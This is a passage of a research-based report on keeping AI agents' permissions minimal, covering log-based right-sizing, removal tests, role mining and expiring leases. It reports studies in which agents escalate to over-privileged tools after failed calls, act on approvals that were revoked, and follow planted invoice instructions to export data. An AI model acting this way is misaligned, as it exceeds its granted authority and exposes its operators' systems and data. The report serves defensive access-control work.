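Failed calls caused most of GPT-5.2's violations. It chose a powerful tool first in only five tasks, after trying one limited tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. The test is rather strict, since many people would also try something else after two failures. It also makes every limited tool fail at first, which rarely happens in ordinary work. The rates therefore measure how agents react to failed calls and probably overstate how often they normally choose excessive tools.

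Yang and colleagues tried three remedies:

- **Instructions.** They told the agents to prefer tools with minimal privileges, to avoid elevated permissions unless necessary, and to retry at the same level before moving up. This lowered the violation rate, but it helped less once limited tools had failed.
- **General safety training.** They used an existing method that teaches agents to refuse harmful requests. It reduced Qwen2.5-7B's score for harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its violation rate rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. For a second model, Ministral-8B, the violation rate fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%.
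- **Training on privileges.** They showed models examples of careful tool choice, then used reinforcement learning to reward success with limited tools and penalise early use of powerful ones. The violation rate of Qwen3-8B fell from 64.9% to 27.0%. A version of Qwen3-4B that reasons before answering reached 18.9%, and the models kept at least 95% of their scores on tests of general ability.

Training on privileges clearly worked best, but the training tasks had the same design as the test tasks. Both included temporary failures and powerful tools that always worked, so the improvement may be smaller in a different environment.

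Right-sizing, which removes permissions that the logs show as unused, can remove the wrong permission when an agent habitually uses a more powerful tool than it needs. Suppose an agent can correct an article's date through the normal editing tool or an administrator's override, and it always uses the override. After 90 days, the log shows the administrator permission in use and the editing permission unused. Right-sizing then keeps the more dangerous permission and removes the one the agent should have used. A company can avoid this by withholding the powerful tools while it collects the logs and adding one only if a task fails without it.

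### What agent logs leave out

Right-sizing also requires the company to know which agent used a permission. If ten agents share an account and each needs three permissions that the others don't, the account has 30 permissions and all of them are used. The software finds nothing to remove, although every agent can use 27 permissions it doesn't need. Delegated access causes the same problem, because an employee's own use of a permission can make it look as if the assistant needs it too. Giving each agent its own account solves the first problem, and the second requires logs that distinguish the assistant's actions from the employee's.

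Microsoft warns that even a log of every tool call may not show who authorised an action, under what role, or whether it was within the intended scope. It recommends recording the agent's identity, its role and effective scope, the resource, the action, the time and any user the agent acted for. A shared reference number should link the agent's request to the tool call and to the effect in the target system. For right-sizing permissions, the role and scope matter most, because without them the company can't reliably match an action to a permission.

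Many companies don't have complete records of what their agents do. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that, of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers surveyed, 84% said they could see how AI systems access their data and systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. These figures are self-reported, so the real share with complete logs could well be lower.

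Cloud providers can define use broadly. AWS's data on when a role last accessed a service includes attempts that AWS denied. In Google Cloud, a program can test which permissions on a list it holds, and every permission it tests counts as used. An agent that checks its access this way at the start of each session could make all of its permissions look used.

Malicious instructions can also make an unneeded permission look necessary. If a planted sentence in an invoice makes the agent export the supplier list, the log records a use of the export permission, and right-sizing keeps the permission for another 90 days. In principle, an attacker could repeat the instruction every few weeks to stop the company from removing the permission. The company should therefore exclude use caused by attacks from the usage data, but it can only do so for attacks it has noticed.

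Changing tasks are the hardest problem to solve because better logs don't help. The general assistant from the previous section needs to write to a code repository on two days out of 90. Right-sizing with a 90-day window keeps the permission for the whole period. A shorter window would remove the permission sooner but interrupt the assistant more often. As with periodic reviews, one decision covers a long period in which the need comes and goes.

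### Longer windows, trial removal and quick restoration

Waiting longer before removing an unused permission reduces mistaken removals. AWS keeps data on the use of its services for at least 400 days, which is long enough to include anything that happens on a fixed date every year. But a 400-day window leaves excess permissions in place for 400 days after their last use, and many agents won't exist for that long. A company could set different windows according to risk, for example 30 days for releasing payments and 400 days for reading an old archive.

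The company could also test a removal with a trial denial, which blocks an unused permission but keeps the original grant on file so that the company can lift the block immediately. The main benefit is that a mistaken removal does less harm. A 30-day trial after a 90-day observation window adds little information about rare use. For a permission used at random once a year on average, the chance of seeing no use falls only from 78% to 72%.

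People tend to notice when they have removed a permission that an agent still needs, because the work that depends on it stops at once. This is the main argument for removing permissions when in doubt and restoring them if the removal was a mistake.

The argument is weaker for agents because they may not stop when a call fails. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, many agents responded to a temporary error by choosing a more powerful tool. Nobody knows whether they would react the same way to a denial, but a company could cause this by blocking a limited permission while leaving a stronger one in place. It should therefore remove the stronger permission first and check how the agent completed its tasks during the trial, since a lack of complaints is weak evidence that the removal was harmless.

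Restoring a removed permission shouldn't be fully automatic either. If every denied call restored the permission, a malicious instruction could restore it by making the agent attempt the call. Requiring a person to approve each restoration can prevent this, provided they review requests more carefully than most users review permission prompts. Approval takes time, though, and even a short delay may be too long for a permission needed in an emergency.

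### Testing whether the task succeeds without a permission

A removal test checks what an agent needs. The company takes away one permission and sees whether the agent still succeeds, as suggested earlier for the reconciliation agent. Luo, Shen and colleagues (2026) turn this into a general method in *PRISM*.

They define how necessary a tool is for a task, given the other tools S that the agent has, as a difference between two probabilities:

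Necessity = P(success with S and the tool) − P(success with S alone)

A result near zero means that the agent doesn't need the tool for this task, given the other tools it has. If two tools can replace each other, the agent may succeed when either one is removed but fail when both are, so testing each tool separately isn't enough.

One example is an assistant with 47 tools, 21 of them high-risk. Its task is to find a failed software release in the logs and file a bug report. With all its tools, it succeeded 93% of the time. The success rate fell to 5% without the tool for reading files in cloud storage, and to 8% without the tool for creating a bug report. Removing the tool for running commands made no measurable difference, although the assistant had used it to search the logs in 31% of its runs. When it couldn't run commands, it read a copy of the logs in cloud storage instead.

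Removing only the permissions that logs show as unused would have kept the command tool, which is among the most dangerous tools an agent can have. The removal test shows that the assistant can work without it.

Testing every combination of 47 tools is impossible. PRISM therefore runs only 512 tests for each benchmark and trains a model to predict the results of the others. It then groups similar tasks into roles and searches for a small set of tools that still allows each role's tasks to succeed. It also tries to limit the *blast radius*, the share of high-risk tools that an attacker could reach after taking control of the agent through one of its tools.

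Luo and colleagues tested PRISM on three public benchmarks with 325 tasks and 160 tools. The table compares it with full access, roles derived from call records (RoleMiner), and policies people wrote for each type of task (Progent).

| | Tasks completed | Tools available | Blast radius |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full access | 79.4% | 45.7 | 100% |
| RoleMiner | 64.2% | 21.4 | 58.6% |
| Progent | 76.3% | 14.0 | 33.8% |
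| PRISM | 78.2% | 9.9 | 15.9% |

PRISM removed more than three quarters of the tools, and the small drop in completed tasks was not statistically significant. In 486 attacks from one of the benchmarks, malicious instructions led agents with full access to carry out at least one high-risk action 58.2% of the time, compared with 20.5% under Progent and 6.1% under PRISM. Most of the remaining failures involved tasks that needed permission to change something.

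For right-sizing, the most relevant comparison is between PRISM and a method based on how often the agent had called each tool. When the researchers removed one or two tools, PRISM correctly predicted in 88.7% of cases whether the task would still succeed, compared with 66.8% for the usage-based method. When they removed most of the tools, which is closest to least privilege, the figures were 81.4% and 55.4%. Because PRISM was wrong in almost one case in five at that level, a company should test the final set of permissions on its most important tasks before enforcing it.

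Luo and colleagues also replaced PRISM's removal tests with usage statistics and left the rest of the system unchanged. The share of completed tasks fell from 78.2% to 69.5%, and the blast radius nearly doubled to 31.2%. This is good evidence that the removal tests account for much of the improvement.

All these results come from simulated environments, where tools return a narrower range of answers than in real use. The method also needs a test environment that the company can reset after each run. This is practical for the reconciliation agent, which works on files and a ledger that the company can copy, but much harder for an assistant that emails real people and uses other companies' systems. PRISM also relies on future tasks resembling those it has tested. When it cannot confidently match a new task to one role, it gives the agent only the tools that the two most likely roles share and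 asks the user to approve the others. This happened in 6.8% of sessions, and Luo and colleagues expect it to happen more often as tasks change.

Removal tests don't on their own solve the problem of rarely used permissions. If the test tasks cover only ordinary days, they will leave out the year-end accounts and the restoration of a lost database, just as a 90-day log does. But a company can add a simulated year-end or emergency to its tests at any time, without waiting for a real one to appear in the log.

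## Deriving permission sets from records

Right-sizing compares one agent's permissions with its own use. A company can also look for patterns across many identities, such as the permissions that all its support agents share. *Entitlement mining* means deriving roles, rules or suspect assignments from records of the permissions each identity holds, uses or was granted. Most of the research concerns employees, and much of it is about replacing thousands of individual grants with a manageable number of roles. A 2022 literature survey by Kern and colleagues found 61 papers on improving access policies, 42 of which dealt with roles.

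### What the records can show

The easiest record to get is the table of who holds which permission. It lists current access, including mistakes, and doesn't distinguish needed permissions from excess ones. Kern and co-authors warn that a company that works from this table alone will reproduce its existing errors. Adding each holder's department or job title makes the patterns easier to interpret, but these details can be out of date too.

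Usage logs provide evidence that the table lacks. Any denied requests they record may also indicate missing permissions, although a denial doesn't prove that the holder should have the access. Many applications don't supply such logs for employees, and analysing the logs can amount to workplace surveillance. The surveillance problem largely disappears for agents with their own accounts.

Transaction logs list every grant, revocation and change of personal details with its time. Such a log might show that an employee became an expert on Wednesday and received the reviewer role on Thursday, which suggests why the role was granted. Kern considers a new employee's first permissions more likely to be right than later ones, because nothing has accumulated yet. Reviewers tend to approve permissions when in doubt, so those they revoked in an access review were very likely excess.

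### Role mining on a small table

Suppose a company has three finance agents and two support agents, which hold 16 permissions between them.

| Agent | Read invoices | Read orders | Create entries | Release payments | Read tickets | Answer tickets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices | yes | yes | yes | yes | | |
| Credit notes | yes | yes | yes | yes | | |
| Expenses | yes | yes | yes | | | |
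| Support | | | | | yes | yes |
| Returns | | yes | | | yes | yes |

The agents need 14 of these permissions. An administrator mistakenly granted the other two, which let the agents release payments. The mining software doesn't have this information.

Role mining starts by finding groups of agents that share permissions. All three finance agents can read invoices, read orders and create entries, and both support agents can read and answer tickets, so each group could become a role. The company must then decide what to do with the three remaining permissions: two to release payments, and the Returns agent's permission to read orders.

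An exact model keeps the finance agents' permission to release payments and the Returns agent's unusual permission as direct assignments outside the roles. A more compact model adds permission to release payments to the finance role, since most finance agents have it, and drops the Returns agent's unusual permission.

*Weighted structural complexity* (WSC) is a common way to compare such models. It adds up the elements that somebody has to maintain:

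WSC = w₁ × roles + w₂ × agent–role assignments + w₃ × role–permission assignments + w₄ × links between roles + w₅ × direct assignments

A link between roles means that one role includes another. The weights let a company count some elements more heavily than others. With all weights set to 1 and no links between roles, the results are:

| | No roles | Exact model | Compact model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
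| Roles | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Agent–role assignments | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Role–permission assignments | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Direct assignments | 16 | 3 | 0 |
| **WSC** | **16** | **15** | **13** |
| Permissions over-granted | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Permissions missed | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last two rows compare each model with the original table. The compact model over-grants one permission, because the Expenses agent can now release payments, and misses one, because the Returns agent can no longer read orders. It gives the agents three permissions they don't need, one more than the original table did.

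The compact model also makes the old excess permissions official. Before the mining, permission to release payments was an unusual entry on two agents' lists, and a reviewer might have asked about it. Afterwards, it is part of the finance role. A reviewer who checks roles sees only that a finance agent has the finance role, and every new finance agent can release payments from its first day.

WSC can't detect this problem. Suppose the company instead mines the usage log, in which neither agent has ever released a payment. Mining then produces the same two roles as in the exact model, plus one direct assignment for the Returns agent. This model also has a WSC of 13, so complexity alone gives the company no reason to prefer it, even though it is the safe one and grants exactly the 14 needed permissions.

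### Association rules

An association rule says that identities with one feature usually have another, for example that agents which create entries also read invoices. Its *support* is the share of all agents that have both features. Its *confidence* is the share of agents with the first feature that also have the second:

Support = agents with X and Y / all agents

Confidence = agents with X and Y / agents with X

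| Rule from the table above | Support | Confidence |
|---|---:|---:|
| Creates entries → reads invoices | 3/5 = 60% | 3/3 = 100% |
| Reads orders → reads invoices | 3/5 = 60% | 3/4 = 75% |
| Creates entries → releases payments | 2/5 = 40% | 2/3 = 67% |
| Releases payments → creates entries | 2/5 = 40% | 2/2 = 100% |

Large companies have too many possible combinations of features to check them all. The Apriori algorithm, a standard method, starts with single features and drops any that are too rare. It then builds larger combinations only from the ones that remain, since a combination can't be more common than any of its parts.

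Exceptions to a strong rule are candidates for correction, but correcting them in this table would be a mistake. Expenses is the only agent that creates entries without releasing payments, so software that looks for missing permissions would suggest letting it release payments. Returns is the only agent that reads orders without reading invoices, so software that looks for excess permissions would suggest removing its permission to read orders. Both agents have exactly the access they need. The two permissions that are excess conform to a rule with 100% confidence, so a search for exceptions would miss them.

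Entitlement mining compares the permissions of people in the same group, so an excess permission that most of them have will look normal. It is better at finding access that one person kept after moving to another group, because few of their new colleagues have it.

### Rules learned from changes

*Transaction Logs in Access Control* (2025), by Kern and three co-authors, proposes learning rules from logged changes to access. If many employees receive or lose a certain role soon after joining a department, the log yields a rule about who should hold that role. Software can then look for people whose current access contradicts the rule. Excess permissions that employees already hold are less likely to distort such a rule, because it comes from decisions somebody made when employees moved.

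Researchers tested the idea at a large producer of pharmaceutical technology with 35,559 digital identities and 13,801 roles, where two systems logged changes to access. They ran the Apriori algorithm on changes connected with job moves and selected 20 rules with a confidence of at least 95%. They found 1,157 role assignments in which someone held a role that, according to these rules, people with their attributes were unlikely to hold.

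The company's experts confirmed that selected rules were plausible. They also looked at some of the 1,157 assignments and confirmed that these included likely cases of excess access worth investigating further. Checking the whole list would have taken too much work, so they didn't, and the number of assignments that were excess is unknown. Nobody measured how much excess access the rules missed.

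A rule that holds for 950 people out of 1,000 has 95% confidence, but all 50 exceptions could be legitimate, for example because those employees stand in for absent colleagues. High confidence therefore doesn't mean that 95% of the contradicting assignments were wrong. The list is best used to choose what a reviewer should look at first, since automatically revoking everything on it would be risky.

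### Redundant permissions are not excess permissions

Records can also reveal *redundant* permissions, which a person holds by more than one route. *Maintain High-Quality Access Control Policies* (Kern, Baumer and colleagues, 2023) describes a clean-up at a large financial company with 7,344 users and 662 applications. The users held 3,666,181 authorisations, counting each route separately, and 1,134,596 of them were redundant.

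The researchers had only read access to the company's systems, so they simulated the changes on imported data. They first deleted 590 roles that had no users or no permissions. They then removed about 24,600 direct assignments that duplicated access from a business role, a role based on someone's place in the organisation. Because one assignment can carry many permissions, this removed 254,084 authorisations, or 22.39% of the redundant ones.

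The clean-up didn't reduce what anyone could do. The total minus the redundant authorisations was 2,531,585 both before and after it. An employee who could release payments through both a business role and a direct grant could still release them through the role after the direct grant was removed. The researchers had no logs of use, so they couldn't measure excess permissions, and they list finding these without logs as an open problem.

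Removing redundancy can still help with excess later, because revoking a holder's only route to a permission removes the access. If a reviewer revokes one of two routes, the holder keeps the access and the reviewer may believe it is gone.

The second round of the clean-up shows the danger of role mining on a larger scale. Whenever all the employees in a business role already had the same permission or system role, the software recommended adding it to the business role. The researchers couldn't ask the real role owners, so they simulated owners who accepted 80% of the recommendations. The accepted recommendations added 6,537 permissions and 2,447 links to system roles, which made about 71,800 direct assignments unnecessary. Over both rounds, WSC fell by 9.56%.

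If all the employees in a role had the same excess permission, this step made it part of the role. Kern and colleagues give no minimum number of employees for the check, so in a role with one holder, any permission that person has would qualify, including access left over from an earlier job. Real owners might have caught such cases, but simulated owners who accept at random could not.

### Using past revocations to find similar excess

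Suppose a reviewer revokes the Invoices agent's permission to release payments. The Credit notes agent is in the same department and has the same other permissions, so its permission to release payments now looks suspicious too. The revocation exposes the error that both role mining and association rules treated as normal, because it adds information that wasn't in the table.

The method that found 30 mistaken approvals at the telecommunications company works on this principle. It describes each decision by the attributes of the employee and the permission, plus the reviewer's answer. It trains a separate model on each reviewer's past decisions. It then uses the other reviewers' models to predict what the answer should have been, and treats an approval as suspect if it conflicts with their predictions.

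Kern reports that the models learned to approve nearly everything because nearly all the decisions in their training data were approvals. Many models had to judge employees and permissions unlike any in that data, and some had been trained on a single decision. The researchers therefore weighted each model by how much it had been trained on similar cases, which considerably increased the number of suspected errors found.

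Copying past revocations can also spread mistakes. In the marketing-department experiment, participants with no preselected answer wrongly removed about eight permissions for every 60 they rightly removed. If software copied each revocation to ten similar employees, each mistake could interrupt the work of all ten. Kern remarks that revocations very likely indicate real excess, which supports using them as leads, but someone still needs to check the similar cases.

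### Agents have few peers and short histories

These methods need many comparable identities. If software learns a rule from the same table that it checks, a rule with 95% confidence and one exception must cover at least 20 agents, since 19/20 = 95%. Two exceptions require 40. A company with five or fewer invoice agents can't find exceptions this way.

A rule with no exceptions is weak evidence if it comes from a small group. If only 37% of agents of one type needed a permission, all three agents in a random group would still need it 5% of the time. Ruling out a true share below 95% with the same certainty takes 59 agents without an exception.

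Some companies run hundreds of similar agents created from one blueprint. Their permissions match because they were all inherited from that blueprint, so the match reflects a single decision. Comparing the agents can reveal permissions that somebody later added to one of them, but not whether the blueprint itself grants too much.

An agent's history is often short, and its changes of task may go unrecorded, so the method based on job moves would have little data to use. The time of each grant could still help. For the accounts-payable agent described earlier, the log would show six permissions granted in January and seven more in May, when an administrator assigned the clerk's role to fix an error. That is a good reason to review the May permissions first, though an agent's first permissions may also be excessive, especially if the developer had to guess what it would need.

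Luo and colleagues argue that companies cannot reuse classical role engineering directly for agents, so PRISM groups tasks instead of agents. The same agent can then have a different permission set for each type of task.

### Permission sets from the task description

Agents have a written instruction for nearly every task, a record that employees usually lack. A language model can read the instruction before the work begins and propose the permissions it requires. This method doesn't need data on peers or past activity, and it avoids copying old excess permissions because it doesn't start from the agent's existing ones.

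*Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (Yan, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models can work out which permissions a task needs. Its benchmark, AuthBench, has 120 realistic tasks for coding agents that work through a command line. The model receives the instruction and access to the environment, and must state which files the agent may read, write or execute. People reviewed the correct permissions for each task. Programs check whether the agent can complete the task under the proposed policy and whether an attack succeeds.

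Leading models left out permissions that a later step required and granted others that were sensitive or that the task didn't use, often in the same policy. For example, a policy for repairing a failing build might omit a helper script that the tests run, yet allow the agent to read a file of passwords. Making the model more cautious would fix the excess permissions but leave the omissions as they were or make them worse.

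Letting the models reason for longer didn't solve the problem. Each became more consistent in its own type of error, either granting too many permissions or leaving out ones the task needed. Yan and colleagues attribute this to asking the model to find every necessary permission and reject every unnecessary one in a single answer.

One method splits the job of choosing permissions into two steps. The model first simulates the task from beginning to end and lists everything it might need. It then checks whether each entry has a basis in the task and whether it is sensitive. This improved success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% for models that tended to grant too little, and it reduced successful attacks for every model tested.

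Small omission rates matter because one missing permission can stop a task. Suppose a task needs 20 permissions and a model finds each independently with 98% probability. It finds all 20 only 67% of the time. In the other third of cases, the agent fails, looks for another route or asks the user, who will probably approve.

Choosing among ready-made bundles of permissions doesn't avoid the problem. *FORTIS* (2026) gave ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, descriptions of skills, which are packages of instructions and tools for a type of work. One test checked whether the models chose the skill with the least authority sufficient for the task. Another gave them a skill and the full list of tools, and checked whether they stayed within the skill's authority. The prompts contained ordinary documentation without privilege labels, and the first test didn't tell the models to prefer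 less privilege. According to *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026), the models showed substantial over-privilege. A company that wants narrow choices should at least ask for them explicitly.

### Vague tasks and more than one right answer

A task description can be too vague to determine the permissions. "Pay the outstanding invoices" doesn't specify which ones, up to what amount or from which account. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) presents PAuth, a system that derives the permitted operations from the text of the task and asks the user about any others. Its test set, confusingly also called AuthBench, contains 100 user tasks and 634 calls that deviate from them. It includes both vague tasks and more precise versions of them. PAuth is supposed to allow the calls for a precise task but prompt the user about those for a vague one. This is sensible,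 but users who write vague tasks will get more prompts, and people approve nearly all prompts.

Even a precisely defined task may have more than one minimal set of permissions. A set is minimal if removing any permission from it would leave the agent unable to do the task. For example, an agent might be able to find out who wrote a document using either access to all files or access to everyone's activity history. Each option exposes information that the other doesn't.

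*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) searched the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish for tasks with more than one minimal permission set. Between 29.8% and 33.3% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's workplace services, had more than one, compared with 3.2% of the Google tasks. The alternatives always authorised different operations. A simple risk scale often doesn't help to choose between them. Microsoft's scale, for example, gives the same level to one permission that reaches 355 functions and another that reaches 11. The paper recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant.

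If a benchmark accepts only one minimal permission set, it will count a different but equally narrow set as both an over-grant and an omission.

### Permission sets from the agent's tools

Choosing the right tools for a task requires an accurate list of the tools the agent has. *AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) builds this list from the agent's code and behaviour. It searches the code for possible tools, then writes a prompt to trigger each one, runs the agent in a controlled environment and checks whether the agent called the tool. It also suggests tools that the code search may have missed and tests them in the same way. It then labels each tool as low-risk or high-risk, by default according to whether the tool makes lasting changes.

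The researchers assembled 500 test agents from a pool of 20 tools. The software found 99.7% of the agents' tools and listed no false ones. It also made no errors on six existing agents. Its list covers only tools that an agent can call, so it may still understate the agent's effective authority.

AgenTRIM limits the agent's tools at each step of a task. If the agent proposes only low-risk calls, it keeps access to all the low-risk tools. If it proposes only high-risk calls, it gets just the tools it asked for. If it proposes both, the high-risk calls have to wait. A second model, which doesn't see the agent's reasoning, then compares each high-risk call with a summary of the task so far and can reject it.

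Betser and colleagues tested AgenTRIM on AgentDojo, a public benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 629 variants that contain malicious instructions. Attacks succeeded less often with AgenTRIM than with any of the benchmark's own defences, and agents completed more tasks with it than with no defence. AgenTRIM also compared well with four newer systems, but the researchers took those systems' results from other papers, so differences in set-up may explain part of the gap.

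Agents used only about 25% of the tools that AgenTRIM made available, and nearly all the unused tools were low-risk. Agents reportedly used 100% of the high-risk tools they received, but largely because AgenTRIM provides such a tool only after the agent has asked to call it.

Treating all reading as low-risk is a weakness, because an agent with every reading tool can collect private data at one step and, if the second model approves, send it out at a later one. Companies can change the labels, and they probably should for an agent that handles confidential data.

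The labels can also be wrong. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) had a language model classify 3,264 tools as reading, writing or administering, using their names and descriptions. An independent person who rated 150 of the tools agreed with the model on 82% of them. In 20 of the 27 disagreements, the model chose "write" and the person chose "administer", so the model tended to understate the privilege.

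Imperfect labels may still be useful. When the researchers showed them to agents in the 544-task benchmark described earlier, premature use of powerful tools fell by up to 19.3 percentage points. With most models, however, agents mainly tried the limited tools first and then used a powerful one anyway. Adding an instruction to prefer low privilege worked better. With both the labels and the instruction, one model completed 51.1% of the tasks without a powerful tool, up from 18.8%.

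### Checking the task against the log

Neither a task description nor a usage log alone reliably shows which permissions an agent needs. Parkinson and colleagues note that an agent's needs can change as the work reveals new subgoals, so even a good initial estimate based on the task description may become too narrow. A usage log includes permissions that the agent used but the task never required.

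A company could compare the permissions a model proposes for a task with those the agent uses. If the agent never uses a proposed permission, the model may have proposed too much, or the step that needs it may be rare. If the agent uses a permission that the task doesn't call for, it may have discovered a new subgoal, chosen an unnecessarily powerful tool or followed a malicious instruction. For example, if an instruction planted in an invoice made an agent export the supplier list, the comparison would flag the export for investigation, because the agent's task was only to process invoices. None of the studies above tests this comparison, and it would work poorly for vague tasks, which can justify almost any action.

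## Expiring access and continuous review

Permissions that fit one task stop fitting when the task ends, so a person or system still has to revoke them. Vendors often recommend "continuous" governance for this. Okta, for example, advises companies to revoke an agent's access as soon as its behaviour suggests misuse. The term "continuous" covers four proposals that work quite differently.

| | What starts it | Who or what decides | If nobody acts |
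|---|---|---|---|
| More frequent reviews | A date | A reviewer | The access usually stays |
| Event-triggered reviews | A change, such as a new tool, a new owner or unusual use | A reviewer or a fixed rule | The access stays, unless a rule removes it |
| Re-evaluation of live sessions | A token request, a risk signal or the action itself | Software that applies a policy | Software keeps applying the existing policy |
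| Expiring access | The end of a set period | Whoever may renew the grant | The access ends |

More frequent reviews are the least new of these options because they use the same reviewers and lists. They reduce exposure but require more work. A company can make removal the default by withdrawing every permission that no reviewer confirms by the deadline, so the review works much like an expiring grant.

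### Reviews triggered by events

In an event-triggered review, a company checks access when it has a particular reason to. If GitHub added a new function to the coding assistant's tool server, the company would check the assistant's access then, and the reviewer would have one change to consider instead of a long list.

In March, Microsoft (2026) described rules that continuously check agents for inactivity, a missing owner, risk signals or policy violations. A rule can notify the owner, flag the agent for review, or disable or delete it if nobody responds. *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a website that tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, lists a preview policy that notifies owners after 60 days without activity, disables the agent's identity after 90 and deletes it after 455. This policy would catch abandoned agents, but not an agent that runs every night and holds ten permissions it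 never uses.

Some events lead only to a notice. When an agent's sponsor changes jobs or leaves, Microsoft's software can email the sponsor's manager and co-sponsors, but the agent's access stays the same if the manager ignores the email. In May, Microsoft (2026) said that customers still regularly confirmed agents manually, and that it planned to automate more of this process.

A bigger problem is that permission creep often produces no event to trigger a review, since the end of a one-off task usually leaves no record. Detecting unusual use also requires a usual pattern to compare it with. The reconciliation agent has one, but the general assistant hardly does because it does something different every day.

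### Rechecking access during live work

Software can also check access while the agent is working. Microsoft says its access policies for agents apply when an agent requests a token and can block agents with a high risk rating. But *Microsoft Entra Agent ID* notes that policies aimed at agent identities don't apply when an agent acts on a user's behalf, because the system then treats the user as the subject. A policy for all agents would therefore not cover the general assistant when it uses its employee's delegated access.

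Checking access when an agent requests a token also leaves a gap before the agent acts. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collected 17 security advisories from three agent products in which an approval and the resulting action didn't match. In 12, the approval had never covered what the agent did. In the other five, it had remained in effect after a relevant change, such as a rewritten script or a stricter policy.

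The proposed remedy is to check authority when the change takes effect. The service that makes the change must find a live approval, current facts, finished preliminary steps, an exact match with the requested action, and a permitted route, all belonging to the same justification. Suppose someone approves a change to version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket then moves to version 8, and someone approves a change to that version but later withdraws the approval. A check that tests each condition separately would find a live approval (the old one) and a current version number (from the withdrawn one) and let the change through, although no live approval covers version 8.

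In tests, agents built on five models mostly took unauthorised actions when they were not notified that their approval was no longer valid, even if they could have checked. Timely notices prevented nearly all of these actions for the GPT, Fable and Sonnet models, and fewer for Qwen and Gemma. In a set of coding tasks, the first three models tried to publish 12 times after someone had revoked the approval. A service that checked only whether the code had changed carried out all 12 requests, while one that also checked the approval carried out none. Each check added less than a millisecond.

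*Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) addresses a related fault, in which one approval authorises several actions because the agent repeats its request. Its system gives each approved action a record with a start time, an end time and a number of permitted uses. Repeating the request returns the same record and does not add uses.

These checks make revocation take effect sooner, which shortens L, the delay between a decision and the removal in the earlier formula for how long an excess permission survives. They don't raise q, the chance that anyone notices the excess, because a live check allows an unneeded permission until someone revokes it.

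### Access that ends unless someone renews it

An expiring grant ends access unless someone acts to keep it, whereas a review leaves access in place unless someone acts to remove it. When a sponsor is busy or ignores a reminder, excess access therefore lapses under an expiring grant but persists under a review.

Microsoft's *access packages* bundle group memberships, roles and application permissions under a common policy. If the company sets an end date, the agent loses the access then unless its sponsor requests an extension. Microsoft says the policy can rule out extensions, and a request can start a new round of approval. Permissions that an administrator assigns directly have no such end date, according to Microsoft's *Create Access Packages for Agent Resource Assignments*.

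How much this helps depends on how often people renew access that nobody needs. Suppose each grant lasts D days and somebody renews an unneeded permission with probability p each time. On average, the permission outlives its need by:

Exposure = D/2 + D × p/(1 − p)

This is the formula for periodic reviews with q = 1 − p and no removal delay. If sponsors renewed unneeded access as readily as reviewers approve it, with p at 95%, a 90-day grant would leave the permission in place for 1,755 days, the same as a quarterly review. But renewal requires a request as well as an approval. If sponsors request an extension for 40% of unneeded permissions and approvers grant 95% of those requests, p is 38% and the exposure falls to about 100 days. The exposure falls only because sponsors don't request every extension, not because anyone judges access better.

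Short grants reduce exposure even when renewals are approved carelessly. If grants last one day and an unneeded permission has a 95% chance of being renewed each time, it lasts 19.5 days on average. Reviewing access every day is impractical for a company, but grants can expire daily if the agent requests only the access it needs next.

### Elastic least privilege

Parkinson and colleagues propose a fully worked-out design for expiring access, called *elastic least privilege*. They have not yet tested it in practice. They chose the numbers below for illustration and calculated the results with a short simulation.

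The design sets three limits. The *baseline* is what the agent always holds, at no cost. The *envelope* is the most it may acquire unless its owner changes the policy. The *ceiling* is what it may never hold. In the GitHub example, the user runs one public repository (A), helps with another (D) and has 48 private ones. The coding assistant's baseline lets it read issues in A and D. Its envelope covers reading and writing code in all 50 repositories and opening pull requests, which are proposed changes to code. The ceiling forbids deleting repositories and changing their settings. It also forbids combining untrusted input and sensitive data with a way to reach outsiders or change something.

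Every permission above the baseline is a *lease*, which ends at a set time. Each type of permission has a power: 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. A lease can last at most 60 minutes divided by the power, so the assistant can hold a reading permission for up to an hour and a writing permission for up to 20 minutes.

Leases also cost something for every minute the agent holds them. The price depends on how close the session is to the forbidden combination. If φ is the share of the combination that the session already has, the price of every lease is multiplied by:

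1/(1 − φ)

With one of the three properties, φ is 1/3 and the multiplier is 1.5. With two, φ is 2/3 and the multiplier is 3. With all three, the price would be infinite, and the *issuer*, the trusted program that hands out credentials, refuses the request however much the agent could pay. Repeated requests also cost more, because each earlier request adds 0.25 to a surcharge factor that starts at 1. Each addition halves every 30 minutes.

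The agent's leases draw on a budget that holds at most 600 units and refills at 5 units a minute. The issuer grants a lease only if the budget could cover all the agent's leases, including the new one, for ten minutes, and it withdraws all leases when the budget reaches zero. If a request is within the envelope and the ceiling but the budget can't cover it, it goes to the owner. The agent sees how many units each tool would use and how many its idle leases are using, and it can return a lease early to save units.

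The baseline can change only with the owner's approval. The software proposes adding a permission if the agent has leased it in a set share of its recent tasks, and proposes removing permissions the agent hasn't used. Creep could return if the owner accepts every proposed addition, which would slowly rebuild a broad standing grant.

### A build fix and an attack under the design

In the first simulated task, the assistant has to fix a failing build in repository A. The session already contains untrusted input, because anyone can write an issue, so reading the code uses 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute. Writing to a public repository adds a channel to the outside and raises the multiplier to 3. Reading and writing together would use (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute.

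The assistant reads for six minutes, which costs 9 units. It then requests write permission, which brings the combined price to 14 units a minute with the surcharge, and returns both leases six minutes later. The total is 93 units. Requesting both permissions at the start and keeping them for 20 minutes would have cost 240. Most of the 147 units saved come from returning the leases early. Holding both permissions for the same 12 minutes would have cost 144 units, so reading first saved only 51.

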